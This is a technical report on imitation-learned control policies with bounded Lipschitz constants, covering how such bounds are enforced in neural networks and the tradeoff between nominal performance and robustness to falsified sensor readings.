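# Lipschitz bounds on control policies learned from demonstrations, and the tradeoff between nominal performance and adversarial robustness

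## Feedback policies, demonstrations and the Lipschitz constant

A feedback policy is a rule that turns the measured state of a system into a control action. For example, a drone's autopilot maps its tilt and speed to motor commands. Engineers can derive such a rule from a model of the system or have a computer learn it from recorded demonstrations by an expert. If the policy responds steeply to its input, a small error in a sensor reading, or a small falsification of one, produces a large change in the action. One remedy is to bound the policy's Lipschitz constant during learning. This constant is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. But a policy with a tight bound may be unable to copy an expert who reacts sharply, which suggests a tradeoff between performance when the sensors are right and robustness when they are wrong.

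### Plant, policy and cost

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. At time step t, the plant has a state xₜ, a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and receives an action uₜ. Its dynamics f give the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). The policy π gives the action, uₜ = π(xₜ). The plant and policy together form the closed loop, in which each action changes the state that the policy uses to compute the next action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) contrasts this with open-loop control, where the policy generates actions without access to the state. Sensor errors therefore don't affect an open-loop controller, but it also can't use accurate measurements to correct its actions.

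To compare policies one needs a price. A stage cost c(x, u) charges for being away from the target and for the effort of getting back, and the discounted cost adds up the charges along the whole trajectory:

V(π, x₀) = c(x₀, u₀) + γ c(x₁, u₁) + γ² c(x₂, u₂) + …

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later penalties count less. With γ = 0.9, a penalty ten steps ahead counts about 35 per cent as much as the same penalty now.

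The standard case is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. The plant is linear, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, and the stage cost is quadratic, xᵀQx + uᵀMu, where the matrices Q and M weigh deviation against effort. The optimal policy is then linear in the state, u = −Kx, where the fixed matrix K is called the gain.

With a single state variable and a single action, all of this fits on one line. The scalar plant is

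x' = ax + bu, with u = −k(x + δ),

where x' is the next state, k is the gain and δ is an error in the measurement. When δ = 0 the loop reduces to x' = (a − bk)x, so the deviation shrinks whenever a − bk lies between −1 and 1. Take a = 0.9, b = 1, γ = 0.9 and the stage cost x² + u². The optimal gain is then about 0.51, and each step leaves about 39 per cent of the previous deviation (own calculation, as are all later figures for the scalar plant).

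### Learning from demonstrations

In imitation learning, the cost function and the dynamics may both be unknown, and the learner has only recordings of the states an expert encountered and the action the expert took in each. Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to use these recordings. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with the states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs.

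Once a policy starts to run, its errors affect its later inputs, unlike a classifier's errors in labelling photographs. A policy that steers slightly wrong arrives in a slightly wrong state and has to choose its next action there, perhaps in a state the expert's recordings don't cover. On the scalar plant, a policy that uses the expert's gain but adds a constant error e to each action leaves the state resting about 1.6e from the target. This is a mild case, because the error doesn't grow as the state drifts.

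Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, assumed that the expert is smooth and deterministic and that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, both in the plant alone and in the plant under the expert. Even under these favourable assumptions, they constructed a family of problems on which every smooth, deterministic learned policy must do far worse in operation than the best attainable error on the expert's data. If that best error is εₙ with n demonstrations, then on some member of the family the extra cost over H steps is at least a constant times the smaller of 1.05ᴴ εₙ and 1/(ML²), where L is the learned policy's Lipschitz constant and M limits its curvature. Over 100 steps the factor 1.05ᴴ is about 131.

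The theorem covers policies with a Lipschitz cap, so a cap alone does not prevent compounding error. The error arises because the learner does not know the plant. The proof uses two candidate plants, each with an expert that stabilises it and destabilises the other. The demonstrations don't show which plant is the real one, and a policy that imitates well enough to match them will destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that doing nothing eventually outperformed every policy they had trained.

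They also showed that the problem goes away if the loop formed by the plant and the *learned* policy is itself stable, in the sense that at most Cβᵗ of a disturbance remains after t steps, with β below 1. For costs that change no faster than the states and actions do, the extra cost in operation is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − β) times the summed action error on the expert's states. This bound grows only linearly with the Lipschitz constant L and depends mainly on the loop's stability. Demonstrations that spread widely enough over the state space also help, even with plain behaviour cloning.

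The worst case may not be typical in practice, but *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that many empirical works have observed compounding error in behaviour cloning. It lists the usual countermeasures, including injecting noise while the expert demonstrates and using techniques meant to stabilise the learned loop.

### The Lipschitz constant

A function g is Lipschitz with constant L if, for every pair of inputs z and z',

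‖g(z) − g(z')‖ ≤ L ‖z − z'‖,

where the double bars denote length. The smallest L that works is the function's Lipschitz constant. In one dimension it is the steepest slope of the graph.

The constant is global if the inequality must hold for all pairs of inputs, and local if it must hold only for pairs inside some region. For example, the policy u = −x³ has constant 3 on the interval from −1 to 1, constant 12 on the interval from −2 to 2, and no global constant. A local constant is often enough for control, since the state should stay within some ball of radius r around the target. But a measurement with an error of up to ζ can fall up to ζ outside that ball, so the constant has to hold on the ball of radius r + ζ.

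The Lipschitz constant of a linear policy u = −Kx is exactly ‖K‖, the largest factor by which K can stretch a vector. Two actions differ by −K(x − x'), which is at most ‖K‖ times as long as x − x', and some direction attains this bound. The same holds around every state, so the local and global constants are equal. With K = [0.6 0.8], a unit error in the first state variable changes the action by 0.6, a unit error in the second changes it by 0.8, and a unit error along (0.6, 0.8) changes it by 1, which is ‖K‖. For the scalar plant, the constant is |k|.

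A policy's Lipschitz constant depends on the units of its states and actions. Measuring a position in centimetres instead of metres reduces the constant with respect to that position by a factor of 100 but doesn't change how the machine behaves. The constants of two policies are therefore comparable only if both policies use the same scaling of states and actions.

Write α* for the expert's constant and α for the cap on the learned policy. The cap limits the effect of a false reading at once:

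‖π(x + δ) − π(x)‖ ≤ αζ whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ζ.

This is a guarantee about one action at one moment. It doesn't yet say anything about cost.

### False measurements, and how an attacker would choose them

The threat throughout is an error δₜ of norm at most ζ in the measured state at each step. The policy computes its action from xₜ + δₜ, while the plant continues from the true xₜ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalized this setting for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards. In their example, a car plans its route from an inaccurate GPS position and hits a wall. The worst case covers ordinary sensor error as well as deliberate attacks. Recent work such as *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still defines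 the attack as a change to the observed state that leaves the underlying process alone.

A gust of wind is a different kind of trouble. It pushes the plant itself and is therefore a process disturbance, even if every sensor reads correctly. The scalar plant shows why the difference matters here. With a push w added, the loop becomes

x' = (a − bk)x − bkδ + w.

The measurement error is multiplied by bk, so a smaller gain lets less of it through, but the push enters at full strength whatever the gain. A smaller gain also changes a − bk, which determines how long the effects of either one last, so a policy that is robust to measurement errors may handle wind poorly. Other work on robustness changes the plant's parameters, such as a mass or a length, or corrupts the action after the policy has computed it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021)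 warns against confusing these settings with perturbed observations, since "robust reinforcement learning" is used for several of them.

Once the threat model is fixed, an attacker must still choose an objective. The simplest is to change the current action as much as possible, as in the maximal action difference attack of Zhang and colleagues. The Lipschitz bound directly limits this change. Maximising cost over the whole trajectory is more damaging, and a large change in one action does not necessarily raise that cost.

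Suppose a cap of α = 0.2 has pushed the gain on the scalar plant down from 0.51 to 0.2. The state is 1, and the attacker may falsify a single reading by 0.5 in either direction. Both choices change the action by the same 0.1. If the sensor reads 0.5, the policy corrects too little and the total cost rises from 1.86 to 2.08. If the sensor reads 1.5, the policy corrects more strongly than its gain would otherwise allow, which this sluggish policy needed anyway, and the cost *falls* to 1.69. An attacker who looks only at the size of the action change can't tell the two apart. (At the optimal gain the direction would make no difference, because the unperturbed action already sits at the bottom of the cost curve and a departure either way costs the same.)

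Finding the worst sequence of readings is harder than finding the worst single one. But as *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) points out, once the policy is fixed, an attacker who knows the policy and the plant faces a sequential decision problem, and can use reinforcement learning to find a nearly optimal attack.

The gap between the two aims can be very large. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary trained policy for a simulated two-legged walker that earned an average reward of about 4,620 when undisturbed. Their maximal action difference attack reduced the reward only to 4,469, while an attack with the same perturbation budget, guided by a learned estimate of long-run reward, reduced it to 914. On a simulated humanoid the two attacks did nearly equal damage, so the gap varies with the task. Still, surviving the action-difference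 attack alone is weak evidence that a policy is robust.

### Regret and deterioration

Two quantities keep score. Let π* be the expert's policy, π̂ the learned one, and let the starting state range over the ball of radius r. The regret R is the largest extra cost of the learned policy over the expert's when nothing disturbs the measurements:

R = max over x₀ of [V(π̂, x₀) − V(π*, x₀)].

The deterioration S compares the learned policy with itself. It is the largest rise in cost that false readings of size at most ζ can cause:

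S = max over x₀ and δ₀, δ₁, … of [V(π̂ with δ, x₀) − V(π̂, x₀)].

A low S is easy to get, because a policy that ignores the state has S = 0 and falsified readings can't change its actions. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which an adversary reduces the optimal policy's reward to zero by making one state look like another. The adversary has no effect on a policy that acts at random in every state. That policy still earns some reward under attack, but it earns less than the optimal policy when there is no adversary.

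On the scalar plant, with starting states between −1 and 1 and ζ = 0.2, the expert has R = 0 and S of about 0.24, while the policy u = 0 has R of about 2.23 and S = 0. From the starting state 1, the total control loss is about 1.70 for the expert under the worst attack and 3.69 for u = 0 with or without an attack. The policy u = 0 has the lower S but performs much worse even when the expert is attacked, so S means little without R.

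Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti studied in 2021 how a Lipschitz cap affects both quantities when the learner has only an expert's demonstrations and no prior model of the plant or the task. Their upper bound on R shrinks as α rises towards the expert's own Lipschitz constant, and their upper bound on S shrinks as α falls. From these bounds, and from simulations that showed the same trends, they concluded that there is a tradeoff between nominal performance and robustness to false measurements. The bounds alone don't establish this tradeoff, because an upper bound can change while the quantity it bounds stays the same.

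Their wording has varied in strength. The abstract calls the tradeoff "potential", while an earlier version of the abstract was more categorical. *Learning Robust Models for Control*, a University of California, Riverside thesis that includes the Lipschitz framework, calls the tradeoff between performance and robustness "fundamental in nature". The thesis uses that phrase for its results on machine learning models in general, which are the starting point for its work on control policies.

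## How a Lipschitz bound is enforced during learning

### The constrained problem

With a cap on the Lipschitz constant, behaviour cloning becomes a search for the best imitation among policies that are flat enough. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, pose the problem as

minimise (1/NT) Σ L(π(x), u) over π, subject to lip(π) ≤ α.

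The sum runs over N demonstrations of T steps each. Each term uses a strictly convex loss L, such as the squared difference, to compare the policy's action π(x) at a recorded state x with the expert's action u. The constant lip(π) is the Lipschitz constant of π on the ball of radius r that contains the demonstrations.

If α is at least α*, the expert's policy satisfies the constraint, so the learner can match every demonstration. If α is smaller and two demonstrations require a slope steeper than α between them, the learner cannot match both.

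On the scalar plant, the expert's gain is 0.51. Suppose the cap is 0.2 and the demonstrations are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Under the squared loss, the best capped policy is then u = −0.2x, which has a smaller gain than the expert but still applies zero control at the target. If the demonstrations cover only the states between 0 and 1, the best capped policy is u = −0.2x − 0.155. This policy matches the expert on average over the data, but it applies a control of −0.155 at the target. If the same linear policy is used for negative states, the state settles about 0.52 from the target. A cap below α* can therefore add an offset to the policy as well as reduce its gain, and the offset depends on where the demonstrations lie.

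The framework comes from earlier work on classifiers by Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*. They searched over all Lipschitz functions instead of fixing a network first. This keeps the problem convex, because the average of two functions with constants of at most α also has a constant of at most α. They proved that exactly one function attains the minimum. On a convex region, the constraint on pairs of inputs is equivalent to a limit on the gradient, |∇π(x)| ≤ α, at almost every point. Each point then has its own multiplier λ(x) ≥ 0, and the best function satisfies

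−(1/μ) ∇·(μλ∇π) + g = 0,

where μ is the density of the data and g(x) is the average derivative of the loss at x. Where the slope is below α, λ is zero, so g must be zero too and the function fits the data there as if it had no cap. Where the slope reaches α, λ can be positive, and the first term spreads the outputs to neighbouring inputs in the way heat spreads through metal.

### Solving it on a graph

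To compute a policy, Al Makdah and colleagues replace the ball with a finite graph:

1. Sample points X₁, X₂, … uniformly from the ball and link pairs of them with edges.
2. Assign each demonstrated state to its nearest sampled point.
3. Choose one action ûᵢ for each point, minimising the total loss between ûᵢ and the expert actions assigned to that point, subject to |ûᵢ − ûⱼ| ≤ α|Xᵢ − Xⱼ| on every edge.

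This is a convex problem with finitely many unknowns. The solver attaches a multiplier λᵢⱼ to each edge and adds the terms λᵢⱼ(|ûᵢ − ûⱼ|² − α²|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|²) to the loss. In each iteration the actions take a small step that lowers this sum. Each multiplier then rises if its edge violates the cap and falls, though never below zero, if the edge has room to spare. (Both papers print α instead of α² in this expression. Taken literally, that would enforce a cap of √α.)

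For example, suppose the expert's actions on the scalar plant are 0.51 at the point −1 and −0.51 at the point 1. These actions differ by 1.02, but the points are 2 apart, so a Lipschitz cap of 0.2 allows a difference of only 0.4. The multiplier grows until the learned policy's actions at these points are 0.2 and −0.2.

This method's solution has weaker guarantees than a solution to the continuous problem. The iterations satisfy the edge constraints only in the limit, so a user who stops early should check them. The constraints also cover only pairs of points that share an edge. If the shortest path between two unlinked points is 1.4 times the straight-line distance, their actions may differ by up to 1.4 times what the bound α allows. A sampled point with no demonstration nearby adds nothing to the loss, so only the edge constraints restrict its action.

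The policy also needs actions for states between the points. In their classification experiments, Krishnan and colleagues used the value at the closest point, which gives a function with jumps and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant. With this rule, if every pair of points satisfies the cap and every state is within d of some point, a measurement error of size ζ can change the action by up to α(ζ + 2d) (own derivation). When the action is a single number, the formula π(x) = minᵢ (ûᵢ + α|x − Xᵢ|) removes the jumps. It passes through all the chosen actions and has a Lipschitz constant of at most α.

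The larger difficulty is that the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If every state in the ball must lie within r/10 of a sampled point, comparing volumes shows that n state variables require at least 10ⁿ points. That is 10,000 points for a vehicle with two positions and two velocities, but 10¹² for a drone with twelve state variables (own calculation). The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. Krishnan and colleagues applied the method to images of handwritten digits, using 5,000 points. They placed the points by clustering the images and linked each to its five nearest neighbours, instead of constraining all of the roughly 12.5 million pairs. This works when new inputs resemble the old ones, which is no longer the case when a controller drifts away from its demonstrations. Under mild conditions, the solution approaches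 that of the continuous problem as the data and the graph grow, but Krishnan and colleagues left open how large the gap is at a finite size.

### Why the product of layer norms is loose

For larger problems, engineers usually represent the policy with a neural network. A feedforward network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function σ, the activation:

zₖ₊₁ = σ(Wₖzₖ + bₖ), for k = 0, …, L − 1, with z₀ = x and u = W_L z_L + b_L.

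The common activations have slopes between 0 and 1, at least after rescaling. One example is the ReLU, which returns max(0, v). A linear map Wₖ stretches a difference between two inputs by at most its norm ‖Wₖ‖, the activation does not stretch it at all, and the next layer starts from the result. The factors multiply, so

lip(π) ≤ ‖W₀‖ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

This bound takes little compute, but it assumes that every layer stretches the same input difference by its maximum factor, which is often impossible. For example, the network y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) computes |x|, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Its two layers have weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), each with norm √2, so the bound is √2 × √2 = 2. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the bound to 10.1 (own calculation).

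Wang and Manchester (2023) note in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks, so no known method computes it efficiently in general. Training therefore has to rely on a certified bound, a proven upper limit that may be well above the true constant.

### The semidefinite bound

A tighter bound comes from Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method uses the fact that an activation never reverses a change as well as the fact that it never enlarges one. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δvᵢ be the resulting change before the activation of hidden unit i, Δzᵢ the change after it, and Δy the change in the network's output. Since the activation's slope lies between 0 and 1,

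Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ) ≥ 0 for every unit.

Now look for positive weights mᵢ and a number α such that, for all possible changes,

α|Δx|² − |Δy|²/α ≥ 2 Σ mᵢ Δzᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δzᵢ).

The right side is never negative, so |Δy| ≤ α|Δx| and α bounds the Lipschitz constant. The inequality means that a certain quadratic expression in the changes is never negative, or equivalently that a certain matrix is positive semidefinite. Finding the smallest α is then a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

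For the network that computes |x|, with α = 1 and both weights mᵢ equal to 1, the left side minus the right side is (Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)². This is never negative, so the method certifies the exact constant. It also certifies the exact constant for the rescaled version, because the weights mᵢ can compensate for the scale of each unit.

The semidefinite bound can be larger than the true Lipschitz constant. The network y = max(0, −x) − max(0, x) computes −x and also has a constant of 1, but its semidefinite bound is 2. The condition does not involve the biases bₖ, so the bound has to hold for every choice of them. With a bias of 1 in each unit, both units are active between −1 and 1, and the slope there is −2. Both examples were calculated for this report.

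The 2019 paper also claimed an even tighter variant that replaces the single weight per unit with a fuller matrix of weights. Wang and Manchester report that this claim is false, and another group found a counterexample. The variant fails because two units with the same activation function can respond differently to the same change if they start from different values. Only the version with one weight per unit gives a valid certificate.

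The other limitation is the amount of computation required. Wang and Manchester describe the program as workable for moderately sized networks, with fewer than about 10,000 units. Training under the constraint is harder than checking a finished network, because the set of weights satisfying a given bound is not convex. Earlier methods that corrected the weights during training, or added a barrier term to the loss, became slow at about 1,000 units. Much of the later work on estimators tries to handle larger networks. Some methods split the large program into many small ones, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) continues this line. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents the 2019 program as a way to estimate the constant by convex relaxation.

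### Layers with the bound built in

Another approach is to express the weights as a function of free parameters, so that every choice of parameters gives a network within the bound. Ordinary gradient training then needs no constraint. The four constructions below each produce a layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Scaling the network's input and output each by √α gives the whole policy a certified bound of α.

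**Spectral normalisation** divides a free matrix V by its largest singular value, giving W = V/‖V‖. W can be any matrix of norm 1. Its other singular values may be much smaller, so input changes in most directions can shrink at every layer. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) notes that the true Lipschitz constant of such a network is often far below the certified bound.

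**Almost-orthogonal layers** avoid computing a singular value. They rescale each column of V:

W = V · diag(Σⱼ |VᵀV|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The diagonal matrix of row sums minus VᵀV is always positive semidefinite, so WᵀW can't exceed the identity and ‖W‖ ≤ 1. After training, W tends to have singular values close to 1. But the formula can't produce every matrix of norm 1. For example, no V gives the matrix that subtracts the mean of three readings from each of them. If V is that matrix, the formula returns 0.87 times V (own calculation).

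**Cayley layers** are exactly orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every change. For a square free matrix X, set Z = X − Xᵀ and

W = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z).

Because Zᵀ = −Z, the matrix W is orthogonal (WᵀW = I). The formula produces rotations but not reflections, and it excludes rotations with an eigenvalue of −1, such as a half-turn in the plane. An orthogonal layer also can't damp one direction while preserving another, so a policy that should react strongly to position and weakly to velocity has to get this difference from its activations or from layers that change the number of variables.

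These three constructions bound each linear map separately, so they cannot represent some functions that satisfy the overall Lipschitz bound, whatever their parameter values. For example, if a ReLU network has one input, one hidden layer and one output, and both linear maps have a norm of at most 1, its slope at the far right can exceed its slope at the far left by at most 1. The steepest symmetric V-shape it can represent therefore has slopes of −½ and ½, although a Lipschitz bound of 1 allows slopes of −1 and 1 (own derivation).

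**Sandwich layers**, from Wang and Manchester, put the activation inside the construction:

g(h) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

A version of the Cayley transform for rectangular matrices computes A and B from free parameters. Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries that rescales each unit before the activation and reverses the rescaling afterwards.

The layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Wang and Manchester prove this from the semidefinite condition; the shorterargument here is this report's own. The layer's derivative is 2AᵀJB, where J is diagonal and contains the activation slopes, all between 0 and 1. For any unit vectors p and q, let a = Ap and c = Bq. Each product aᵢcᵢ, multiplied by a slope between 0 and 1, is at most (aᵢ + cᵢ)²/4, so 2aᵀJc ≤ ½|a + c|². The matrix [A B] has norm 1 and the vector (p, q) has squared length 2, so |a + c|² ≤ 2. Therefore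 2aᵀJc ≤ 1 for all unit p and q, which means the derivative's norm is at most 1.

Wang and Manchester proved that a network has this form if and only if its weights satisfy the semidefinite condition for the chosen α. Individual layers can therefore have norms above 1 if neighbouring layers offset them. For example, the form includes the |x| network at α = 1, although both of its layers have norm √2. In one of Wang and Manchester's trained networks with a certified bound of 1, the product of the layer norms was about 65.9. The form also includes every linear layer of norm at most 1. It excludes some weights whose true Lipschitz constant is below α, such as the two-unit network for −x when α is below 2. This may not matter in practice, since other weights can often represent the same function on the region of interest.

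Wang and Manchester measured how much of the allowed slope each construction uses by training networks with eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters to fit a square wave. A square wave has vertical jumps, so a good fit uses all the allowed slope. They then searched for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change and divided this ratio by the certified bound. The table also includes SLL, a residual layer that adds its input to a correction: h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹σ(Wᵀx + b), where the diagonal matrix T is large enough to keep the Lipschitz constant at 1.

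| Certified bound | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | Almost-orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 90.5% | 72.8% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 67.9% | 64.5% | 47.9% |

These ratios are lower limits, because a better search might find a steeper pair. They also depend on both what a layer can represent and how well it trains. Still, under a nominal cap of 10, networks with Sandwich layers reached about twice the slope of those with almost-orthogonal layers. Sandwich layers also did better on a harder task, classifying the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. Networks with about 3 million parameters reached 30.4 per cent accuracy on clean images with almost-orthogonal layers, 48.7 per cent with orthogonal layers and 54.2 per cent with Sandwich layers.

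Barbara and colleagues found that spectral normalisation severely hurt the undisturbed performance of control policies, while Sandwich layers could improve robustness without that loss. A loss of performance measured at some α may therefore come partly from the layer used to enforce the bound.

The better layers take more computation to train because the Cayley formula requires a matrix inverse. After training, a fully connected Sandwich network can be converted into an ordinary one. For policies that read camera images, *LipKernel* (2024) constructs convolutional layers from similar matrix inequalities. Unlike Sandwich convolutions, which treat the image as if its opposite edges met, its layers allow ordinary zero padding at the edges and account for pooling.

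### Weight normalisation for behaviour cloning

Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, chose a simpler construction. They measure each weight matrix by its infinity norm ‖W‖∞, the largest sum of absolute values along a row. This norm limits the change in the largest output component when no input component changes by more than one unit, and computing it takes only additions. Each layer has its own trainable bound cᵢ, and the network uses the rescaled weights

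Ŵᵢ = Wᵢ · softplus(cᵢ)/‖Wᵢ‖∞, where softplus(c) = ln(1 + eᶜ).

The norm of layer i is exactly softplus(cᵢ), which is always positive, so the layer cannot collapse to zero. The product P of these norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. Training can give each layer a different norm, whereas spectral normalisation fixes every layer's norm at 1. But P is still a product of layer norms, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is a loose bound.

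The training loss includes an extra term, η · max(P − α, 0), where α is the target and η = 0.001. This term is zero once P is below α, whereas an earlier method for computer graphics penalised P itself and so kept pushing the network to become flatter. The new term doesn't guarantee that P will fall below α. If an increase of 10 in P above the target reduces the imitation loss by more than 0.01, the total loss falls and training favours the steeper policy (own calculation). The final value of P is still a valid certificate, and users should report it rather than the target.

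### Constraints, penalties and certificates

Wu and colleagues formulate the learning problem with a hard constraint but train with a penalty. When training penalizes a certified bound, the user learns the bound only after training and may have to retrain with a different η to reach the intended one. If the bound is instead built into the layers, the certificate holds throughout training, even if training stops early or the policy fits the data badly.

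Other penalties act on the policy's measured behaviour instead of a proven bound. A gradient penalty computes the policy's slope at sampled states and increases the training loss wherever the slope is too steep. It does not measure the slope between samples. If the action changes by 0.5 between two samples 0.01 apart, the average slope between them is 50, but the penalty can still be zero.

Local smoothing methods search around each demonstrated state for the small perturbation that changes the action most, then train the policy to reduce that change. A stronger search may find a worse perturbation, and the method doesn't examine states far from the data. Wu and colleagues point out that such adversarial regularisation gives no certificate. These methods may still produce robust policies, and because they don't rely on a loose bound, they don't force the policy to be flatter than necessary.

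Randomised smoothing gives a different kind of certificate. It adds Gaussian noise to the policy's observations so that the average total reward provably stays above some threshold under perturbations of limited Euclidean size. Wu and colleagues note that this work considers only stochastic policies, which choose their actions partly at random.

### The norm and the units

A Lipschitz bound α is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses. The Euclidean norm suits an attacker whose total perturbation across all sensors is limited, while the infinity norm suits one who can shift every sensor by up to ζ. In the second case, the error's Euclidean length can reach ζ√n for n sensors, so a Euclidean bound α guarantees only that the action changes by at most αζ√n, or 28αζ for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. Barbara and colleagues make the same point about their video-game policies, whose Euclidean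 bounds guarantee little against attacks that alter every pixel slightly.

The output norm matters in the same way. Wu and colleagues convert their infinity-norm bound into a Euclidean one by multiplying it by the number of action components. Multiplying by the square root of that number would be enough, so with 16 components their Euclidean bound is four times larger than necessary (own calculation).

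Input scaling affects the bound even more directly, because many training pipelines divide each state variable by its standard deviation in the data before it enters the network. If the demonstrations barely vary in one variable, say with a standard deviation of 0.05, a network with a Lipschitz bound of α in the scaled variables can have a Lipschitz constant of up to 20α in the original units. Wang and Manchester normalised their images when testing against actual attacks but not when computing certified accuracy.

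One sensible choice is to divide each state variable by its sensor's expected error. If the position sensor is accurate to 0.01 and the velocity sensor to 0.1, the gain K = [0.6 0.8] becomes [0.006 0.08]. Its norm is about 0.08, and nearly all of that comes from velocity (own calculation). A cap in these units would restrict the response to velocity and leave the response to position almost unrestricted. In the original units, the same numerical cap would limit both responses equally, even though the position reading is ten times more accurate.

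## Error away from the demonstrations

A learner can compare its policy with the expert's only at the recorded states, but the machine will also visit other states. The Lipschitz bound limits how much the two policies can differ at those states. Al Makdah and colleagues use this limit to bound the learning error ε, the largest difference between the learned and expert actions anywhere in the ball of radius r.

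### From the nearest demonstration to the whole ball

Take any state x in the ball and let xᵢ be the nearest demonstrated state. Then

π̂(x) − π*(x) = [π̂(x) − π̂(xᵢ)] + [π̂(xᵢ) − π*(xᵢ)] + [π*(xᵢ) − π*(x)].

The learned policy's action changes by at most α‖x − xᵢ‖ between the two states, and the expert's by at most α*‖x − xᵢ‖. What remains is the learned policy's error at the demonstrated state. Therefore

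‖π̂(x) − π*(x)‖ ≤ (α + α*)‖x − xᵢ‖ + ‖π̂(xᵢ) − π*(xᵢ)‖.

The covering radius ρ is the largest distance from any state in the ball to its nearest demonstrated state. Taking the worst case of each term gives

ε ≤ (α + α*)ρ + ε_train,

where ε_train is the largest error at any demonstrated state. Neither the plant nor the training method enters the argument, so the bound holds for any policy with a Lipschitz constant of at most α. For a neural network, α can be the certified bound, but a loose certificate then weakens the guarantee.

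ε_train is a maximum, while training minimises an average. With 1,000 recorded states, a mean squared error of 0.0001 still allows an error of 0.32 at one of them (own calculation).

The bound is tight at the edge of the ball and often very loose inside it. Suppose the expert is the scalar policy u = −0.51x, the slope cap is α = 0.51, and the learned policy matches the expert at two neighbouring demonstrated states. Between those states, the learned policy must follow the expert's straight line, because any other path would exceed the cap somewhere, so the error is zero. Beyond the outermost demonstration, no further point constrains the learned policy, so it can slope the opposite way and its error can grow by 1.02 per unit of distance, the most the bound allows (own derivation).

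A careful choice of policy halves the error bound. When the action is a scalar, the data and the cap α determine the highest and lowest possible actions at every state, and Lipschitz interpolation uses their midpoint. A proof in *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) implies that without noise, and with α at least α*, the midpoint is wrong by at most (α + α*)ρ/2.

### How many trajectories make ρ small

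The rest of the theorem by Al Makdah and colleagues bounds the probability that ρ is large. Fix a target distance d and choose m points in the ball, as many as will fit with every pair at least d/2 apart. If ρ exceeds d, some ball of radius d contains no demonstrated state. One of the m points lies within d/2 of that ball's centre, so the smaller ball of radius d/2 around that point is also empty. So it is enough to bound the probability that at least one of the m smaller balls is empty.

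Each trajectory starts at a uniformly random state. If every small ball covers at least a fraction v of the region's volume, all N trajectories miss a given one with probability at most (1 − v)ᴺ. Adding the m probabilities gives

P(ρ > d) ≤ m(1 − v)ᴺ.

Al Makdah and colleagues use an inclusion–exclusion formula for disjoint regions instead of this sum. But the small balls in their proof can overlap, because their radius equals the minimum distance between their centres. The proof therefore doesn't justify the formula as printed. The sum above doesn't require disjoint regions and leads to the same conclusion (own derivation).

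For a fixed d, the probability falls exponentially as N grows. But with n state variables, m and 1/v both grow roughly as (r/d)ⁿ, like the number of points in the graph method. For a vehicle with two positions and two velocities, the simple sum requires about 7,000 trajectories to ensure, with 95 per cent probability, that every state lies within r/2 of a demonstration, and about 125,000 for r/4 (own calculation). These counts are pessimistic because the proof halves the radius of the balls, but a better proof can't remove the exponential growth with n.

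Reznikov and Saff proved in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold* (2015) that the expected covering radius of N random points shrinks in proportion to (log N / N)^(1/n) on regions such as balls and cubes. The best possible placement gives a radius proportional to N^(−1/n), as *Points on manifolds with asymptotically optimal covering radius* (2016) notes, so random sampling is worse by only a logarithmic factor. Halving the covering radius ρ takes roughly 16 times as many points with four state variables and 4,096 times as many with twelve.

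If the states of interest lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension replaces n in the exponent. A machine with twelve state variables that operates on a two-dimensional surface would need only about four times as many points to halve ρ. The guarantee would then cover only the surface, and a false reading can easily fall outside it.

### Why the edge stays thinly covered

The N demonstrations contain NT states in total, but these cover much of the ball only sparsely. A successful expert brings the state towards the target, so most of the points lie close together near the origin.

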